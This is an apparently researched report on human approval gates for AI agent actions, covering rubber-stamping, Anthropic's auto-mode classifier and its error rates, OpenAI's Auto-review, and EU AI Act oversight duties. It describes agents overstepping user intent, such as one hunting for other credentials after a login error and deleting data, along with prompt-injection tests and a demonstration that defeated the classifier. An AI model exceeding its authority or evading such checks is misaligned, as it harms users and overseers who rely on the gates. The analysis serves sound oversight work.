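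If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. In one task, a cooking video game with 16 steps, the agent had a 93% success rate per step, so it would finish without a mistake only about 31% of the time. In such cases, checking partway through is usually worthwhile.

Forty-eight people tested the schedule while supervising a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played the game. They needed an average of 229 seconds to get a correct result with checks along the way, and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review, and 39 of the 48 preferred checking along the way.

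The study measured time, not how many dangerous actions people caught. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had far more reason to look for mistakes than an ordinary approver does. Every mistake in the model is also one the agent can fix by redoing the step, which isn't true of a payment to the wrong account. As an agent becomes more reliable, the schedule calls for less frequent confirmation, however much damage a rare mistake would do. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. For an irreversible action, the check has to come immediately before it.

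### Grouping related requests

Software can collect 40 refunds into one list instead of interrupting someone 40 times to approve them. A $4,000 refund is much easier to notice in a list with 39 refunds of about $40 than in a separate prompt. Batch review can also bring together steps that look harmless one at a time, as in the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues studied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends batch review as one form of oversight, on the grounds that people can't approve each action in long and complex tasks.

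The recommendation to group requests has little direct evidence behind it, because none of the experiments with agents described here compared a grouped request with separate ones. The obvious danger is a single "approve all" button, which lets one bad item through with 39 good ones. A safer list would let the approver refuse individual items and would put the unusual ones first. It would also leave out anything that needs a different kind of judgement, such as a database deletion.

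Grouping makes the agent wait until the list is complete, but it can do other work in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends pausing only the steps that depend on the held action. After the decision, the system should check that those steps still fit current conditions before running them.

### Typing the name of the target

Some services make users type the name of a project or database before deleting it. A user who has stopped reading can click "yes" from habit, but typing a name like "customers-live" requires at least a glance at it.

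The nearest evidence comes from software installation. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to draw attention to the most important information in a security dialog in *Your Attention Please*. Some only changed the dialog's appearance, while others temporarily blocked the risky choice. Lecture slides from Tufts University describe versions that made people wait, interact with the dialog or read the software publisher's name. Once people were used to the dialog, the blocking versions made them two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

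This is encouraging because the designs still worked after users had become habituated, which is one cause of rubber-stamping. But the starting rate was low. If it was close to the 14% of users who noticed a changed dialog in the team's habituation experiment, even tripling it would leave more than half of people unaware. Making a dialog longer doesn't have the same effect, since the Tufts slides also report that the number of clicks needed to pass a browser warning didn't affect how many people did.

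Typing the name of the affected item takes a few seconds, which is fine for a rare deletion but too slow for 200 file edits. It helps only if the name tells the approver what the action will affect. In the PocketOS incident, a user could have copied the storage volume's identifier without learning what the volume held. Users can also paste a name without reading it. If the agent controls the same keyboard or browser, the typed name doesn't prove that a person was involved.

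### Delays and questions

A forced delay gives people time to think before they answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a delay as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick judgements so that people reason about the decision. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI adviser identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

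Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or click a button to request it. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient.

| How people got advice | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
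| With one of the forcing designs | 27% | 57% |
| No advice | 49% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, and all three did about equally well. Without any AI advice, though, people did even better on those questions. Overall scores barely differed, which suggests people using the forcing designs also rejected some good advice. Participants tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted a design more, so companies that choose prompts by user satisfaction may pick the wrong ones.

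A delay at a confirmation gate would probably help less than the one in the experiment, which hid the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so people could work out their own answer. An approver who sees the agent's request above a greyed-out button already has the agent's answer, and may do something else during the delay. A closer equivalent would be to ask the approver how much an invoice was for before showing the payment. This works only when the approver can find the answer without the agent.

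Research on phishing warnings offers some support. These warnings are closer to a gate because they appear just before a risky click. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues tested briefly disabling the suspicious link, and making people click the link inside the warning, where they could see its real address. The two together reduced click-through rates more than either did alone.

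A 30-second delay on each request would take an hour and 40 minutes of an approver's day at 200 requests a day, and two and a half minutes at five.

Questions can also make people examine a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a mistake, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

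People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people asked to consider changes accepted it most often. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. In the paper's adjusted analysis, however, the assumptions question roughly halved the odds of an accurate response compared with no question. That analysis also reverses which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study gives developers little reason to add either question. It does show that the choice of question can affect how often people accept faulty work, so it is worth testing a question before adding it to a gate.

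### A second approver

Two people who judge a request independently should catch more dangerous actions than one person would. If each catches 13.6% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. The pair would also refuse more good actions. If each person refuses 6% of these, as in Yan's first group, together they would refuse nearly 12%.

The calculation fails if the two approvers rely on each other. The first may read less carefully because a colleague will check, and the second may assume that the first already has. Suppose one careful approver catches 60% of dangerous actions. If sharing the job lowers each person's catch rate below about 37%, the pair will catch fewer than that one person alone.

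None of the studies of agents described here tested two-person approval. AWS recommends a second reviewer only as a fallback when the first doesn't answer. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues offers some support for independent checks, since the radiologists didn't all miss the same cancers. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that overreliance on automated advice affects teams as well as individuals, and the Citibank payment went through three people who all held the same mistaken belief.

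When an action needs two approvers, the second should decide without seeing the first one's answer or explanation, and work from the service's own records. For a payment, that could mean looking up the recipient's account number separately instead of confirming the one on the screen. This doubles the labour and can delay urgent work, so it suits large transfers and deletions of live data.

### A reviewer who did not request the work

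The person who gave the agent its task usually wants it finished. A reviewer with no stake in the result has less reason to hurry and, if reviewing is their main job, no other work competing for their attention. People caught more bad requests in the studies where judging requests was their whole task, but those studies also differed from the rest in many other ways, and none compared how task-givers and outside reviewers judged the same requests.

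An outside approver knows less about what the requester meant. In the branch-deletion incident, an administrator could have seen that the branches belonged to other people, but only the user knew whether "old branches" included them. For actions that affect a whole organisation, it makes sense to ask the requester whether the action is what they intended and the outsider whether its effects are acceptable. An outsider who reviews requests all day may also start approving them out of habit, as other approvers do.

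### Test requests

Airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards which ones were fake. A confirmation gate can similarly show approvers a dangerous request that has no effect if approved. Anthropic's experiment used this method once with each tester.

Test requests with known errors can measure how often approvers catch mistakes, which approval rates can't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting such errors in agents' output and responding to a miss with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. The paper doesn't test these proposals in an experiment.

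Tests might also keep people alert by making dangerous requests less rare. The radiologists in the mammography study missed a much smaller share of cancers when half the cases had cancer. An approver with five real requests and one test a day would see a dangerous request at least one time in six, which is well below half but far more often than in ordinary use. It is uncertain how much this would help someone reading requests rather than searching images.

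Measuring one approver's catch rate takes a long time. An approver who caught 25 of 50 tests could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. More frequent tests would give an answer sooner but add to the workload. Tests also fail if approvers learn to recognise them, for example because the planted commands have nothing to do with the task. If an employer punishes misses, approvers may refuse everything, so the employer also has to count refusals of good requests.

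### A worked day

Suppose an agent works for a small software company, where one employee approves its actions. With a gate on every tool call, the employee answers 200 requests a day. The company then cuts the requests to five a day. These figures are invented.

| Actions in the day | Number | New arrangement | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | 120 | Run without asking | 0 |
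| Editing files under version control and running tests | 50 | One plan approved in the morning | 1 |
| Deleting files that the system keeps for 30 days | 16 | Run without asking | 0 |
| Sending a notice to 11 customers | 11 | One grouped request | 1 |
| A payment, a software release and a database deletion | 3 | Separate requests | 3 |

The first row resembles Anthropic's built-in list for Claude Code, which lets tools run without a prompt if they can't change anything. For the last row, the company adds a second approver for the payment and makes the employee type the database's name.

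At eight seconds each, the old requests took about 27 minutes, not counting the interruptions. The same amount of time would now allow more than five minutes for each request, which is enough to open the list of customers or check an invoice.

If five actions in 1,000 are dangerous, the company faces about 100 dangerous actions in 100 working days. Suppose the employee still reviews 60 of them. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the employee would stop about 14 of the 100 under the old arrangement but only eight under the new one. The catch rate has to rise above about 23% for the employee to stop more than before. At 60%, the employee would stop 36. Students in the field experiment still grew careless at close to five requests a day, so the company can't assume that any improvement will last.

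The other 40 dangerous actions now run without anyone seeing a request. Most may be easy to repair, but some won't. The agent could read a file of passwords, as the PocketOS agent did when it found its token, or open a web page that contains a prompt injection. It could delete a file that nobody misses until day 31. It could run a test that turns out to change the live system, or add a fault to code that the employee later releases to customers. The employee would see the request to release the code, but not the edit that added the fault.

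## Why are gates being automated away, and is the replacement safer?

An automated checker can review actions that no person has time to review, such as the 136 searches and recoverable deletions that the small software company let run each day. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to offer such checkers in place of a human approver. By then, many users had stopped approving actions one at a time.

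### How many users already skip the gate

According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40% (Resilient Cyber, *The human in the loop illusion*). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

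Anthropic interprets the rise as users steadily coming to trust the agent. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing the default to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the share among those who stayed.

Permission rules also let many commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of all users had in effect removed the gate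 for shell commands.

In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions and approvers catch 13.6% of them when asked, leaving a quarter of sessions unchecked lowers the overall catch rate to about 10%, before counting the allow rules.

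### Why people want fewer prompts

An agent does no work while it waits for approval. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of its own workforce. In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. One engineer compared the job to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a cut finger.

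Permission prompts probably caused little of that waiting. Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, in which a permission classifier replaces most prompts. Their agents must have been waiting mainly for instructions, answers and reviews, so automating the gate removes only part of the delay.

Prompts are a bigger obstacle when nobody is there to answer them. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. Zhou started an agent at 10 pm, and by 5 am it had produced three proposed code changes. If every command had required approval, the agent would have stopped at the first command and waited until morning. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

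Companies also expect more output. Anthropic found that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Those users chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

Safety is another motive for automating gates. According to Claw Times, OpenAI found that approval prompts led its own developers to take more risks by switching off the restrictions, writing rules that allowed whole categories of commands, or approving actions without understanding them. The software company Gusto gave a similar reason for adopting auto mode.

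Competition probably adds to the pressure to automate gates, since an agent that keeps stopping for approval is likely to seem slow next to one that doesn't. The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI released its checker about a month after Anthropic did, and Anthropic's August announcement compares the two products.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving every command and skipping all checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later, it was the default for many users.

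| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a research preview that users have to switch on |
| April | OpenAI releases Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, also as an option |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |
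| By 23 November | Auto mode is the default on every Claude Code plan |

Hall (2026) reported the August change in *PSA* on the day it took effect, and Ganglani (2026) reported the November one in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default in recent versions applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still choose manual approval, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

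The October announcement extends the change beyond Claude Code, but the safety data Anthropic published with it come only from Claude Code. A classifier that works well on shell commands may do better or worse on the tasks people give the other apps.

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its limits on files and networks stay the same. With the reviewing agent, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. The agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives, but that rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions it catches. In June 2026, Codex still sent these requests to the user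 by default, according to *The End of Code Review?* (2026).

Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute at Nuro. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack for a decision. Auto mode instead normally blocks an action it classifies as dangerous and lets the agent look for another way.

Some companies have added safeguards after an incident instead of removing them, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay on deletions.

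### How the permission classifier decides

In auto mode, many actions never reach the classifier. The harness handles each tool call in this order, according to Anthropic's documentation:

1. It applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules, except for very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python program, which it sets aside until the user leaves auto mode.
2. It runs read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with exceptions for a few sensitive locations. The user can review the edits later through version control.
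3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier then works in two stages, which Anthropic described in March. First, a model answers in one word whether to block the call, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, it reviews the same material again and reasons through the decision before giving a final answer. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

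The classifier has to evaluate what an action would do, not just how the command is worded. For example, if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending internal information outside, weakening security and bypassing review on shared systems.

The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" therefore shouldn't authorise deleting a batch of branches from a shared server. Under its rules, the classifier must also block an agent that starts searching for other credentials after a login error, as the PocketOS agent did.

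The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive but mistaken explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file might contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

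Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real actions that had gone too far when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Withholding the results can leave the classifier without facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or invented it. Anthropic has since made the harness collect some facts itself and give them to the classifier. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any. When the classifier can't determine which folder a command would delete, it also blocks certain forced deletions until the agent writes out the exact path.

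This design gives great weight to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026) tested several defences for agents, including auto mode. The researchers used the system prompt (the developer's background instructions to the model) to make an agent propose particular tool calls, and the classifier denied some of them. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, it allowed every call. That makes sense if the user understands the request, but a user who asks for something dangerous by mistake loses the chance a confirmation gate would have given them to notice.

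Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The classifier also treats a user's restriction, such as "wait until I review before deploying", as a reason to block. It finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always hold.

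### When a person is asked again

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and usually tries another approach. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve a retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts prompting the user again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, nobody can respond to a prompt, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work it can do.

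Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so it reduces the confirmation Claude was trained to seek as well as permission prompts. The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests but doesn't prove that asking questions helps keep agents within their authority. If it does, discouraging questions gives the classifier more bad actions to catch.

### Error rates in the March tests

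Before release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside.

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
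| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous calls. If five calls in 1,000 are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch 4.7 of them and stop about 85 harmless calls. Both stages together would catch about 4.2 and stop four harmless ones. The second stage avoids about 155 false alarms for each additional dangerous call it misses.

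That is a good trade for most commands, because a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry, but not when the missed action deletes a database with no backup. For irreversible actions, a developer could reasonably use only the stricter first stage and ask a person about whatever it flags.

The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Employees refused these actions at the time or someone flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier's model has also changed since March, so these error rates may no longer apply.

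In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) and the agent tried to overwrite the change's history on the server, the classifier might treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every new wording did more harm than good.

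Anthropic concluded that auto mode is much safer than no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It also warned that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Ambiguous requests and attacks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, deliberately gave the agent tasks with ambiguous authorisation. Across 128 such scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This was partly because many risky changes were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check.

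This result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers chose cases where authorisation was hard to judge and counted failures of the whole system, including actions the classifier never received. But it suggests that letting project edits run automatically is riskier than it sounds, since a file in the project folder can control something outside it.

Auto mode has done better against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, which reduced the classifier's miss rate across Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

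Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injections from the company Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with these results:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a checker | Attacks that succeeded with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test provides little evidence about the classifier. The Codex result is better evidence that automated review can help, because the reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

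A test of fixed scenarios can't rule out new attacks. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* discusses an August 2026 demonstration that defeated auto mode and argues that users should rely on isolating the agent from the rest of the system and restricting its network access.

### Real sessions with and without approval

In August, Anthropic compared the harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, and only from accounts that allowed the use of their data. A model graded each session's most relevant actions for severity, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested them. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

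Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the monitoring flags each kind. If people ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 63 of the manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the auto mode sessions (2.4%). Auto mode would have more sessions with serious harm whenever the monitoring flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

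The people and tasks also differed between auto mode and manual sessions. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some users switch it off for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each tool call himself when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to damage a production system, and manual approval will look less safe than it is.

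Other differences could have favoured manual approval. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, so an agent has more opportunities to do harm in each one. Users might also choose auto mode for larger tasks. Without data on session length and type, it is impossible to know which effect is bigger.

Users did not necessarily approve every harmful action in a manual session. Broad allow rules apply in manual mode, so an agent could have run a destructive script without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so part of its advantage may come from restoring checks that users had removed. Manual approval might also have done better without the broad rules.

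The comparison is still useful because it concerns real damage and the settings people actually used. It supports the claim that auto mode was no worse than typical manual use, but it can't show that the classifier caused the whole difference. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning willing users to each mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not.

### The case for replacing the approver

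A classifier doesn't get tired or bored, and in the experiment with 1,053 testers it caught far more of the dangerous commands than they did. It missed 11% of these planted commands and 17% of real overreaching actions, which fits the expectation that real mistakes are harder to recognise.

The classifier should also be compared with what people actually do, because comparing it with an ideal approver who reads every command would understate its benefit. In the quarter of sessions that started with checks off, the alternative to a classifier was usually no review, and in many others it was a quick click.

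An automated classifier can stop serious mistakes that a busy person might approve. At Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an agent that needed permission to read billing records tried to use a role with full control of the account. Anthropic selected these examples, so they don't show how often the classifier succeeds.

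Blocking an action can also be less disruptive than asking a person to confirm it. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions after mid-May included a block, and the agent could often continue in another way. After a false alarm, the agent has to try again instead of interrupting a person.

These arguments say less about rare, clearly worded requests, and nobody has compared the classifier with careful, well-informed approvers on the same actions.

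### The case against

A request such as "fix this bug" leaves many decisions open, and Wang and colleagues argue that no model can recover information that the user never wrote down. They cite research in which asking for clarification improved success on incomplete tasks by up to 74%. A more capable classifier might guess better, but for some requests the agent can only learn what the user wants by asking.

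The classifier's errors support this argument. It usually recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented, a question the user could have answered in seconds. Approvers, though, often can't tell what a command will do. This suggests having the classifier work out the effect and the user confirm it if consent is unclear.

Such an arrangement would bring back some prompts. If it asked about every action the first stage flagged, the March figures imply about 85 false alarms per 1,000 calls, or 17 in a day of 200 calls. That is far fewer than one prompt per call, but probably still enough to become routine. A practical version would ask only about flagged actions that are also hard to undo.

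Wang and colleagues also object that using one model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the classifier. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier, but this doesn't remove mistakes the two models share from training. If both wrongly treat a dangerous command as affecting only local files, the classifier won't stop the agent from running it.

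The classifier and the agent may share some blind spots, but how many is uncertain. In Anthropic's test, a classifier built on Claude stopped 83% of the 52 actions, all of which Claude had tried to take, so their blind spots are far from identical. If they do overlap, a model from another company or a person might catch some of what the classifier misses.

Part of the original case against automation has weakened since April. Wang and colleagues noted that no system in their survey relied on a model alone to judge the user's intent, and took this as evidence that human participation was necessary. Within four months, Anthropic had made a model's judgment the default for many users, though users' own rules still override it. This shows that companies are willing to make the change, but it doesn't show that the change is safe. The earlier practice was likewise only weak evidence that automation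 was unsafe.

People who used to read commands all day may also lose practice at judging them, and when the classifier sends them a request, they may not know what the agent has been doing for the past three hours. None of the studies described here measured whether this happens. The risk of losing practice is greatest for the minority who reviewed commands carefully, because people who approved by reflex had little practice to lose.

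People might pay more attention to the requests that still reach them. At the March error rates, if five in 1,000 calls were dangerous, about half of the calls the classifier blocked would be dangerous. An approver who saw only those would have good reason to look closely, but might also trust the classifier too much.

### Where users keep a human decision

In auto mode, an ask rule still forces a prompt, so a team can let the classifier handle routine commands but require a person's approval before a payment or a software release. Some actions need an ask rule because the defaults don't stop them. For example, the classifier normally lets an agent push code to the main branch of the project it is working on, unless the content breaks another rule.

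The companies that Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode widely but still leave some decisions to people. Zhou turns it off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and checks each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. The default rules mainly check whether a message would reveal sensitive information, so they might not stop one that is just wrong or rude.

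Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow this advice must change modes or write an ask rule before the work begins, because auto mode won't necessarily stop at the right moment. Kunsman said "you're still responsible for what happens," and he decides by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

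## Who answers for an approved action that goes wrong?

A confirmation gate prevents harm only if the approver refuses the dangerous action, but either way it records who decided what, and when. After an accident, that record helps investigators work out what happened and also makes the approver the easiest person to blame. Nobody approved the PocketOS deletion, and accounts of it discuss the model, the access token and Railway's interface. If Crane had approved the deletion, those accounts would probably have been mostly about him.

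### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for an automated system they had little power to control. The nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline, although managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had kept the reactor running.

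The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a closer parallel to a confirmation gate. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly to a stall. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, no certified part has malfunctioned. Similarly, a harness works as designed if it shows a prompt and waits for the answer. If someone then approves a bad command, only that person appears to have failed.

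Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the manufacturer's software. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because months of inquiry had already assigned fault before the press reported the accidents. Someone who approves an AI agent's action has neither protection, because the command was on the screen and the log is available within minutes.

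### One bad command among hundreds

Suppose an employee answers 200 requests a day, one of which is dangerous. At the catch rate Anthropic measured, the employee would approve the dangerous request on about six days out of seven. Most people in that job would do the same, so disciplining this employee and hiring another would change little.

Elish's description fits the approver only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information to act correctly, whereas an approver can stop any action by refusing it. But an employee usually can't control how many requests arrive, what each one shows, or whether the agent has access to the database at all. Responsibility for a missed error should therefore depend largely on who made those choices. An employer who sends shell commands to an employee who can't read them deserves most of the blame. A user who switched off the prompts, or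 who approved a large payment without looking at the recipient, deserves much more blame than that employee.

Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

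### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The company that supplies such a system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
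- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A stop button can't undo an irreversible action. The article also requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, which supports using a confirmation gate where an agent can do permanent damage. But it requires advance approval only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The user of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

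The duty concerning automation bias is modest, because people can know about the tendency and still give in to it. In the study by Li and colleagues, most people missed the problem even with a reminder beside every response.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates.

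Most agents will probably remain outside these rules even then. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The system can be a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or vehicle, or its intended purpose can be on a list that includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. The law firm Arthur Cox says the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that a system with no listed purpose can't be high-risk by the second route. Neither route depends on whether an action can be undone, so a general coding agent that can erase a company's database is unlikely to qualify, while an agent sold for rejecting job applicants normally would.

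According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adding an approver doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class. Listed systems that pose no significant risk can be exempt, but Cuatrecasas reports that this exemption isn't available to an agent that is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. These are interpretations of draft guidelines, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* describes the Commission's thinking about agents as preliminary.

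### When human involvement is only a token gesture

Data-protection law gives companies a reason to add a human approver. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. The restriction doesn't apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision.

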